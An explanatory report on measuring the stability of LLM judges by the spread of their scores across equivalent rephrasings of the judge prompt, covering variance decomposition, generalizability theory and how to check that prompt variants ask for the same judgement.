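# Using the variability of LLM judge scores across prompt rephrasings as a measure of evaluation stability

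## What an LLM judge is and how its scores are used

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) used to score or compare answers. The answers may come from people, other models or the same model. Developers use judges because many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. A script can't check whether a travel article is engaging, for example, and paying people to read thousands of travel articles is slow and expensive. But a judge's score depends on the wording of the request as well as on the answer, so the spread of scores across different wordings can serve as a measure of how stable the evaluation is.

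Suppose an evaluator gives an LLM judge a paragraph explaining why the sky is blue, asks it to "rate the quality of this answer from 1 to 10", and gets an 8. The evaluator then starts a new conversation, asks "how good is this answer, on a scale of 1 to 10?", and gets a 6. (These scores, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) The question, answer, scale and model are the same both times, so a user has to decide how to interpret the two different scores.

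Averaging the two scores to 7 may be reasonable, but the gap between them has several possible explanations. The second wording may lower scores for every answer, in which case the gap isn't specific to this paragraph about the sky and would not change its rank among other paragraphs. This answer's score may be sensitive to small changes in wording. Or the wording may have had no effect, and the judge would have returned a 6 if the first request had been run again. Two scores are too few to distinguish these explanations. Matching scores would not show that the judge was accurate either, since two scores of 8 could both be too high.

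### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's input consists of a judge prompt, followed by the question and the answer under evaluation. The judge prompt contains instructions on what to look for, what scale to use, and how to format the reply. A rephrasing changes the wording of the judge prompt but keeps the requested judgement, the scale, the question and the answer the same.

Many later prompts resemble those in an appendix to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's default prompt for scoring a single answer instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It calls for a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets so that a script can find the number. Other prompts call for the number alone.

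The same paper describes a second format, pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two answers to one question and names the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts, so 100 answers need 4,950, while single scoring needs only 100. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Single scoring may miss small differences that a side-by-side reading would catch, and its scores may shift if the judge is replaced with another model. In either format, the evaluator can give the judge a reference answer to check against.

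Some tasks need a numerical score for each answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, educational feedback and grading against a rubric (a written list of criteria) among them. Numerical scores also make spread easy to describe, because five scores for one answer have a standard deviation, while five pairwise verdicts give only a count of how many went each way.

The scale determines how fine-grained a score can be. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same and changed only the last line of the prompt. The yes/no version asked "Is this response of acceptable quality?" and allowed the replies ACCEPT and REJECT. The 1–5 version labeled each number, from "very poor" at 1 to "excellent" at 5. The 0–100 version used 0 for unusable and 100 for flawless. The 1–10 scale in the earlier default prompt lies in between, but its numbers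 have no labels, so the judge decides what separates a 6 from a 7.

Coarse scales produce ties. If a judge uses K different scores, the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same one is the sum of the squares of each score's share, which is at least 1/K. That means at least 50% for a yes/no verdict, 20% for a 1–5 scale and 10% for a 1–10 scale. Coarse scales also distort spread. A small shift in the judge's assessment leaves the score unchanged unless it crosses a boundary, in which case the score moves a whole step, which on a yes/no scale is the entire range. To compare spreads between scales, one can first map each scale to the range 0 to 1, as Gondara and colleagues did with 1–5 ratings by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. For a 1–10 scale, this means subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so a two-point gap becomes 2/9, or about 0.22.

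### Why the same request can get two scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. When an LLM judge writes its score, it therefore computes a probability for each possible score, and the printed number is one pick from that distribution. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, treat the whole distribution as the judgement. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 6. If the software picks at random in those proportions, the score varies from run to run. If it always picks the most likely score, the result is 7. Weighting each score by its probability gives an average of 7.1, which reflects that 8 was more likely than 6.

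Temperature controls how random the pick is. The model first computes a raw number z for each token. The software then divides every z by the temperature T and makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the 50/30/20 split above becomes roughly 66/24/11. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. If the prompt asks for an explanation before the score, the random picks begin with the explanation's first word, so two runs may produce different explanations before they reach the score.

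Runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which depends on what other users are doing at that moment. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

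In one test, Thinking Machines sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that fixed the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical. The test did not involve grading, but an LLM judge on a shared server runs on the same arithmetic, so its output may vary for the same reason.

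Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Someone using such a model as a judge has to accept repeat noise, the variation between runs with an unchanged prompt, and can measure it only by running the same request several times. Without that check, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the 8 and the 6 is due to wording.

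### What people do with the scores

The most familiar use of judge scores is comparing models. The models answer the same questions, a judge scores the answers, and the model with the higher average ranks higher. The benchmark MT-Bench has 80 such questions, each with a follow-up; AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench also rely on judges. Averaging reduces independent random errors but does not remove a consistent bias. If the errors in individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the average over 80 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.11 points. But if the judge scores one model a point too high on every question because of that model's style, the model's average is also a point too high.

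Best-of-n selection is more sensitive to judge errors. A model generates n answers to one question, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Choosing the highest score favors answers that the judge has overrated. Suppose all the answers deserve a 6 and each has a 10% chance of getting an 8 by mistake. If the errors are again independent, the chance that at least one answer has an inflated score is 34% with four answers and 81% with sixteen. The mistake does no harm when the answers are equally good, but if one of them deserves a 7, a worse answer with an inflated 8 can beat it. Ties also matter, because the software has to break them somehow. Gondara and colleagues use the same step to build training data. They keep the highest-scored of about four responses per question, pick at random among ties, and train a new model on a selection of the responses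 they kept.

Judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, the program can supply the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, note growing interest in using rubric-based judging for training where such checks are difficult. A wrong score in training misplaces one answer and also pushes the model towards whatever earned the score. If the judge makes the same mistake each time, the adjustments add up.

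### Describing a row of scores

Suppose the evaluator scores the answer about the sky with five rephrasings of the prompt and gets 8, 6, 7, 8 and 6. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are, 35/5 = 7. The variance measures how spread out the scores are. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts the mean from each score (1, −1, 0, 1, −1), squares the differences so that the negative ones don't cancel the positive ones, and adds them up to get 4, then divides by one less than the number of scores, which gives 4/4 = 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, also 1 here, and is in the same units as the scores.

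In symbols, for k scores x₁ to xₖ with mean m, the variance is

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₖ − m)²] / (k − 1).

Some authors divide by k instead, which here gives a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89. Dividing by k describes the spread of these five scores, while dividing by k − 1 estimates the spread over the larger pool of wordings from which the five came. The difference is noticeable with so few scores. A second answer with scores of 9, 9, 9, 4 and 4 also has a mean of 7, but its standard deviation (dividing by k − 1) is 2.7, a difference that the means alone don't show. How to combine mean and spread in a ranking is discussed later. This report uses "dispersion" for the spread of one answer's scores across judge prompts.

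Two further measures compare one set of judgements with another. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship between two sets of numbers follows a straight line, so two prompts can correlate perfectly even if one always produces scores two points lower. Cohen's kappa is for categories such as yes and no, and measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a human each accept 70% of answers, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.52.

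### Reliable and wrong

An LLM judge that always prefers the longer of two answers would give the same verdict if its instructions were reworded, if it were asked to be strict, or if it were run again the next day. It would pass any test that looks for changes in the verdict, but it would be no use for finding the more accurate answer unless accuracy happened to go with length.

In measurement theory, this judge is reliable but not valid. Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result when conditions that shouldn't matter change. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an example based on order instead of length, in which a judge that always favoured the first answer shown would be perfectly consistent from run to run. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,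 2026) compares a reliable but invalid judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.

Chen and colleagues measure the distinction with two quantities. The first is the share of harmless edits to an answer, such as a change of formatting, that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. Other edits change the correct verdict, for example by stretching a claim beyond its evidence, and the second quantity is the share of these that also change the judge's verdict. A judge that returns the same verdict for everything scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of the two values is possible, so a high value of the first implies nothing about the second. They edit the answer, whereas a rephrasing edits the instructions, but dispersion belongs with the first quantity because it measures changes in the judge's output where there should be none. Dispersion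 is not affected by a shared bias, which is an error that the judge makes under every wording. If an answer deserves a 5 and five rephrasings all return an 8, the standard deviation is 0 and the score is wrong by 3.

### From one prompt to many

Judging with a single prompt became common in 2023. Zheng and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and published their prompts along with MT-Bench, and other benchmarks soon followed with their own judges. A fixed prompt costs little to run and lets different groups compare results, but it also means that one phrasing, chosen by whoever wrote the benchmark, represents all the others that would have worked equally well.

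*State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, challenged the same habit in model testing. They collected some 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and ran 20 models on 39 tasks. On average, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in otherwise identical instructions lowered one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46. They called for testing models with many paraphrases and choosing a summary that suits the purpose. A developer reporting general performance would use the average, and someone who will settle on one good prompt and keep it would use the maximum. For users who need both strong general performance and a high maximum, they proposed multiplying the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average), so a model with a best accuracy of 0.8 and an average of 0.6 gets 0.64. They reworded instructions for the models being tested,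 but a judge prompt is also an instruction to a model, with wording that someone chose.

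## Why disagreement between rephrasings is evidence about reliability

The 8 and the 6 for the paragraph about the sky are evidence about the judge only if both requests should have produced the same number. The reasoning has three steps, each of which depends on a condition that can fail. First, equivalent instructions should yield the same score, because neither the answer nor the requested judgement has changed. Second, if the scores differ, part of the score reflects the wording. Third, if no wording is better than the others, a single prompt gives only one of a range of equally defensible scores, and someone who sees only the 8 can't tell that the range also includes a 6.

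### Are the instructions equivalent?

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires prompt variants to keep the task or rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant. In Messing's test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth failed the requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses, and Messing excluded it. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, with nearly all of the increase coming from that one prompt.

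Researchers disagree about which prompt changes count as rephrasings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test stability only under surface-level changes, and treat a full-sentence paraphrase or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own test. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) allows much larger changes. It treats a plain prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a "pseudo-RAG" prompt (named after a technique that supplies a model with retrieved documents) as samples from one universe of common strategies. Messing would make step-by-step reasoning a separate factor in the design, since it may change what the prompt measures.

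In practice, two instructions count as rephrasings if a careful human grader would accept the same score as correct under either one, as with "Rate the quality of this answer" and "how good is this answer". "How clear is this answer" and "how rigorous is this answer" are not rephrasings, because a judge that returns a 9 for clarity and a 5 for rigor may be right both times.

### Is the difference due to wording?

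A judge can give different scores under two rephrasings by chance. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, describe two judges that each prefer answer A half the time. One picks at random under every prompt. The other always picks A under half the prompts and always picks B under the rest. With one run per prompt, the two judges produce the same mixture of verdicts, and only repeated runs of the same prompt can tell them apart.

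Feng and colleagues ran a control in which the supposedly different prompts were byte-for-byte identical. With two runs per prompt and answer order, a simple measure of wording dependence was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Correcting for chance brought it to −0.005.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeat runs agree almost always, but the verdict can still depend on the wording. Suppose that one wording gives answer A a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 40%. If the judge always picks the likelier verdict, A wins every run under the first wording and loses every run under the second. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in the model Qwen3.6-27B, using 40 pairs of answers and 48 wordings. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while their corrected measure of wording dependence rose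 from 0.011 to 0.054.

### Is one wording as good as another?

If one prompt's scores match human grades better than the other prompts' scores do, there is more reason to trust that prompt, and disagreement from the others is weaker evidence that its scores are unreliable. If no prompt is known to match human grades better, the choice between equivalent wordings is arbitrary.

A benchmark team usually wants to conclude that one model writes better answers than another, regardless of how the judge prompt is worded. If an equally good wording would have reversed the ranking, the evidence for that conclusion is weak. Other wordings don't matter if the team always uses the same prompt and only wants to reproduce its own leaderboard.

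### The parts of a score

A simple model separates the possible reasons for a score. For one answer, one prompt and one run,

score = μ + q + b + s + i + e.

- μ is the overall mean, here the average score that the answers under evaluation deserve.
- q is answer quality: how far this answer's deserved score lies above or below μ.
- b is the judge's shared bias on this answer.
- s is prompt severity. It is negative for a prompt that lowers all scores.
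- i is the answer-by-prompt interaction, the effect that this wording has on this answer in particular.
- e is repeat noise.

Suppose the average deserved score is 6 and this answer deserves a 5, one point below average. The judge overrates it by 2 under every wording. This prompt generally lowers scores by 0.5, its wording adds 1 for this answer in particular, and random variation in this run adds another 0.5. The score is 6 − 1 + 2 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 8.

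Severity and interaction average zero over the whole pool of rephrasings by definition, because anything common to all the wordings counts as shared bias. A judge that is one point too generous under every prompt therefore has a shared bias of +1 on every answer. The model also requires each answer to have a deserved score. Where experts disagree about that score, the shared bias b is the distance from whichever standard the evaluator adopts.

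When several prompts score one answer, μ, q and b are the same in every score, so they disappear as soon as the evaluator subtracts the mean. If the evaluator averages r runs per prompt, the expected variance across prompts is

V(severity) + V(interaction) + V(repeat)/r,

where V stands for variance. Shared bias is absent from this expression however large it is.

Not all of this dispersion matters for ranking. In the following invented example, three prompts score three answers.

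| Answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

B and C have the same mean and standard deviation. A beats B by one point under every prompt, because the prompts differ only in severity, which cancels when both answers are scored with the same prompts. A also beats C on average but loses to it under prompt 2. An evaluator who looks only at each answer's standard deviation would miss this difference. Shared bias cancels in a comparison only if it affects both answers equally. If the judge overrates long answers and A is longer, A keeps that advantage under every prompt.

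### What averaging over prompts removes

Suppose an evaluator draws k prompts at random from the pool, runs each r times and averages everything. The error of this average is its distance from the deserved score, μ + q. It equals b plus the averages of the severities, interactions and repeat noise. Squaring it produces products such as b times the average severity, but these are zero on average, because severity, interaction and repeat noise are independent and each averages zero. Only the squares remain:

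expected squared error = b² + [V(severity) + V(interaction)]/k + V(repeat)/(k·r).

Suppose the shared bias is 1 point and the variances are 0.3 for severity, 0.5 for interaction and 0.2 for repeat noise. One prompt run once has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2. Running that prompt five times lowers the error only to 1.84, while running five prompts once each, which takes the same number of calls, lowers it to 1.2. With a hundred prompts it is 1.01. Adding prompts shrinks every part of the error except the squared shared bias. The formula applies only if the prompts are independent draws, so five near-copies of one sentence would reduce the error less than these figures suggest.

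Feng and colleagues use a similar decomposition for pairwise verdicts. They collected votes in groups of four, using two wordings and both answer orders, and measured loss as the squared distance between the vote shares and the correct verdict. This loss consists of the scatter of the votes around the judge's average and the distance from that average to the correct verdict. At temperature 0, scatter accounted for only 0.029 of Qwen's total loss of 0.341, so over 90% of the loss came from the second part. Lowering the temperature reduced both parts for Qwen. For Gemma4-31B-IT, it reduced the scatter but hardly changed the total loss.

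Scoring more answers doesn't substitute for using more prompts, because how harshly a prompt makes the judge score affects every score in the average. Messing simulated this using judge scores for matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the result of one arbitrary setup.

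### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has dealt with the same problem for decades, since a pupil's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on the pupil. Classical test theory divides a score into a true score and a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, splits the error by source. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method with an invented writing test. In a first study, many markers score many pupils on several topics, and the scores are used to estimate how much variance each source contributes. Those estimates then predict how reliable other designs would be, such as three topics with two markers each.

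For LLM judges, answers take the place of pupils, judge prompts take the place of topics, and repeat runs take the place of markers. The generalizability coefficient for relative decisions, such as ranking answers that all faced the same prompts, is

V(answer) / [V(answer) + V(interaction)/k + V(repeat)/(k·r)].

V(answer) is the variance between answers after averaging over every prompt and run in the pool. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that would persist with another set of prompts. In Brennan's example, the corresponding coefficient for three topics and two markers per topic is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.027) = 0.76.

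An absolute decision compares a score with a fixed mark, such as "accept anything above 7". A harsh prompt can then cause an answer to fail, so severity counts as error:

V(answer) / [V(answer) + V(severity)/k + V(interaction)/k + V(repeat)/(k·r)].

The same applies to rankings in which different answers faced different prompts, because severity no longer cancels.

The table below uses the variances from the error calculation above and sets V(answer) at 1.5.

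| Design | Expected squared error | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 1 prompt, 5 runs | 1.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 5 prompts, 1 run each | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 20 prompts, 1 run each | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With twenty prompts the coefficients are close to 1, yet the expected squared error is still above 1. This happens because V(answer) is the variance of q + b, which includes shared bias. The scores alone cannot separate an answer that deserves an 8 from one that the judge always overrates to an 8. Suppose that only 0.5 of the 1.5 comes from quality, and the other 1.0 comes from biases that are unrelated to quality and average zero. Even with unlimited prompts, the correlation between the scores and the deserved scores would be √(0.5/1.5), or about 0.58, so a high coefficient does not show that the scores are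 valid.

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to LLMs. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven AI raters with two trained human raters on 120 essays by learners of Chinese and found the human scores more reliable overall. The study varied the model rather than the wording of the instructions to one model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also models judges as raters that differ in severity, and it tests validity separately from stability.

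Rephrasing a prompt can't expose an error that a judge makes under every wording, but comparing its scores with another judge's can, provided the other judge doesn't make the same error. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt severity accounted for less than 0.5%.

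### What a single prompt leaves out

An evaluator can't estimate these variances from one prompt. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". If a writing test has only one topic, a pupil who writes well looks the same as a pupil who happens to suit the topic. Similarly, with only one prompt, the interaction between answer and prompt becomes part of V(answer).

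The inflation can be large. In the table, one prompt with five runs has a true relative coefficient of 0.74. An evaluator with data from that prompt alone would find a variance between answers of about 2.0, which is the real 1.5 plus the interaction's 0.5. The only visible error would be repeat noise, at 0.2/5 = 0.04, so the calculated coefficient would be 2.0/2.04, or 0.98. Brennan adds that averaging the results of many one-prompt studies doesn't remove the inflation, even if every study uses a different prompt, because each study's variance between answers still includes the interaction.

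Studies that rerun the same prompt don't measure sensitivity to wording. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had judges choose the best of five responses 100 times per question, changing only the random seed, the number that initializes the software's random choices. Their reliability statistic measures how well a judge agrees with itself under one set of instructions, so a judge could get a perfect result and still change its verdict after a rewording.

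Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a statistic from a single prompt can be a poor measure of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Because Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent. On the 180 answers with readable output, it was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts. Almost all of its errors were false acceptances, since it accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones.

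Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that is high when answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. It therefore does not measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would also score 0.52. The two values were this close partly by luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470, but the errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it.

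In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. The KR-20 coefficient rose from 0.01 for a set of similar answers to 0.68 for a varied set. A judge with a 10% error rate on one set and a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set had almost the same KR-20, 0.451 and 0.457.

The other two statistics concern pass/fail decisions, and people may mistake them for the judge's accuracy. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. For the correct verdicts, it was between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer possible checklist and counts the sampling as error. For the correct verdicts, it was between 0.75 and 0.85. The judge's actual pass/fail accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.96. Zhu tested one judge on an artificial task,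 but the argument about what the statistics measure doesn't depend on that judge's error rate.

Zhu's remedy is to obtain correct labels or vary the instructions. A simulation of the second option used a judge that always gave the same score when a prompt was repeated but was sensitive to phrasing. Repeating one prompt would have given a perfect coefficient of 1.000. When the judge scored 210 answers under three phrasings, the absolute coefficient for a single phrasing averaged 0.865. Most individual simulated studies gave coefficients between 0.67 and 0.99, so three phrasings are enough to reveal the problem on average but too few to measure it well.

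The coefficient depends on how varied the answers are, even when the prompts are varied too. For this reason, Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues for reading a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. In the table's example, reducing V(answer) from 1.5 to 0.3 would lower the relative coefficient for one prompt and one run from 0.68 to 0.30, with no change in the judge's errors. Evaluators should therefore report the variances alongside the coefficient.

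### If the judge is consistently wrong

The main objection to using dispersion is that a judge can make the same mistake under every wording. Low dispersion therefore doesn't establish that the scores are correct, but high dispersion is still evidence that they are unreliable.

Suppose an answer deserves a score of t and gets k scores with mean m. The average squared error of the individual scores is

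(m − t)² + variance,

where the variance is the version that divides by k. Since (m − t)² can't be negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the variance, whatever t is. For the scores 9, 9, 9, 4 and 4, the variance is 6. A user who picks one of these five prompts at random will therefore have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of at least 2.4 points, and the evaluator can know this without knowing what the answer deserves.

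Dispersion sets a minimum for the error but no maximum, since five matching 8s can all be wrong by the same amount.

Votes can become more consistent while decisions get worse. Feng and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a judge prefers the correct answer 60% of the time and votes four times, twice in each order. The correct answer wins if it gets at least three votes. If order has no effect, it wins 47.5% of the time. Suppose instead that the judge always chooses the correct answer when it comes first and chooses it 20% of the time when it comes second, which is still 60% overall. The scatter of the votes falls by two thirds, from 0.12 to 0.04, but the correct answer wins only 36% of the time because ties are more common.

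High dispersion across equivalent prompts counts against a score from any one of them, while low dispersion only removes one reason for doubt. The minimum error implied by dispersion applies to single-prompt scores, not to their mean. The mean of 9, 9, 9, 4 and 4 is 7, which could be exactly right, though its standard error (the standard deviation divided by √k) is still 1.2 points. For a ranking, the evaluator must also exclude the dispersion that comes from some prompts scoring all responses more harshly than others do. Bias shared by all the prompts might tend to be smaller where dispersion is low, but the model leaves this open, and it would have to be tested. An evaluator who gets five 8s has little reason to blame the wording for any error, but needs a human grade or a reference answer to find out whether there is one.

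## Choosing the rephrasings and perspectives

Measuring dispersion requires several judge prompts that ask for the same judgement. Evaluators usually start from the prompt already in use, generate variants of it, discard any that ask for something else, and give the rest the same scale and output format. They then score every answer under every remaining variant. Checking the variants is the most important step, because a variant that changes the question produces score differences that look just like sensitivity to wording.

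### Generating variants

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) kept the original prompt for each evaluation task and had Claude 3 Opus write four variants, which people then reviewed. They later identified six kinds of surface variation among the variants: the role given to the judge, the form of the instruction (a command or a description of the task), the layout of the criteria, the strictness of the output format, the amount of background, and the formality of the vocabulary. None of these consistently increased agreement between judge models, so there is no known way to word a prompt that all judges interpret alike. Varying several of them at once at least avoids a set of near-copies, which would understate how much scores vary across possible wordings.

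Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to wording, includes this harmless pair for testing factuality:

> Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.

> Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.

It is hard to think of a statement that deserves a yes under one and a no under the other. The next pair looks just as harmless. It comes from the variants that Subasic and colleagues used for the default MT-Bench prompt:

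> Consider coherence, informativeness, and how well the response addresses the user's needs.

> Assess accuracy, completeness, and whether the answer fully addresses the question.

Both prompts ask for an overall rating from 1 to 10, but only the second mentions accuracy. A detailed, well-organised explanation of why the sky is blue that gets the physics wrong could deserve a higher score under the first. A third variant in the group lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. The three prompts are different evaluation perspectives, not rephrasings. In the groups for the factual consistency and fluency of summaries, one variant also gives the judge a reference summary that the other variants lack. Any dispersion in these groups therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of different criteria or information.

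Small differences in the output instructions can also affect the results. In the *JudgeSense* relevance test, the judge picks the more relevant of two passages. Some templates ask for "A or B only" and others for "A or B". With Claude Sonnet as the judge, the scoring script could not parse 32.7% of the replies in one half of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. Bellibatlu therefore does not count Claude Sonnet's relevance result as evidence about wording.

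Scoring n answers under k variants with r runs each takes n × k × r calls, so 100 answers, five variants and two runs take 1,000 calls. *JudgeSense* reduces the number of calls by using only two of its five templates for each item. That is enough to measure how often a verdict changes, but two scores per answer are too few for a useful standard deviation. The way templates are assigned to items can also introduce error. In one build of the benchmark, the template pairs rotated in step with the alternating correct and incorrect statements, so the pair revealed the right answer. Running every answer through every variant prevents this.

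### Checking that the variants are equivalent

Subasic and colleagues measured the similarity of their variants in four ways. Three language models rated the similarity of pairs of prompts, giving averages of 79%, 81% and 84%. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. The overlap in vocabulary (the number of words that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in either) was only 0.38, so the variants were not near-copies. Three people also rated whether the two prompts in each pair required the same evaluation task, giving an average of 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, equivalent to about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

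The human ratings measure the right thing, but an average of 76 can include individual pairs that fail, and the study kept the MT-Bench variants with different criteria. The embedding similarity is weaker evidence because prompts for judging the same kind of answer are bound to resemble one another. Almost all the similarities fell between 0.92 and 0.95, and within that range, greater similarity between prompts was not associated with greater agreement between their scores (correlation −0.11, not statistically distinguishable from zero).

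Instead of rating overall similarity, Bellibatlu audits four specific properties of the templates:

- **Label set:** both templates in a pair must allow the same replies.
- **Polarity:** no template may reverse what a reply means.
- **Construct:** each template must name the quality that its task measures, such as coherence.
- **Near-duplication:** the two templates must not be almost identical, which would make judges look more stable than they are.

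The audit cannot establish that a competent reader would take two wordings to ask the same question, so Bellibatlu states equivalence as an assumption.

The polarity check corrects a mistake in the first version of the benchmark, whose data Bellibatlu has since withdrawn. In four of its five factuality templates, YES meant that the response was accurate. The remaining template read: "Does this response contain factual errors? Answer NO (accurate) or YES (has errors)." A judge that considered a response accurate would answer YES to the other templates and NO to this one. The benchmark compared only the words YES and NO, so it counted the different answers as a change of verdict.

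Five templates form ten pairs, four of which include the inverted template. If all pairs were equally common, a perfectly consistent judge would appear to change its verdict 40% of the time. The withdrawn version reported about 37% for eight of its nine judges. Bellibatlu no longer relies on that figure but still holds that a disagreement rate that hardly varies between models probably comes from the benchmark. An evaluator who sees several unrelated judges change verdicts equally often should check the prompts first.

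GPT-4o-mini had checked that version's 500 pairs of prompts for equivalence and approved 494 of them. The approvals are understandable, since the inverted template asks about the same thing and only the meaning of the reply differs. A polarity check easily catches the inversion. But a check that only looks for the name of the construct could pass the MT-Bench variants, because they all ask about the quality of a response. An evaluator therefore needs both mechanical checks of the replies and readers who consider each pair separately and look for an answer that would deserve different scores under the two prompts.

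### Wording, scale and perspective

An evaluator can vary four things when testing a judge, and a difference in scores means something different for each.

| What varies | Example | What a difference in scores may indicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the instruction | "Rate the quality" becomes "how good is" | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Wording of the answer | A paragraph becomes a bulleted list | Sensitivity to style |
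| Scale | 0–5 becomes 0–100 | Sensitivity to the available numbers |
| Perspective | A literal reader becomes a humour critic | Sensitivity to the role, or two correct judgements that differ |

Repeat noise can contribute to all four. If the evaluator changes two of them at once, the scores cannot show which one was responsible.

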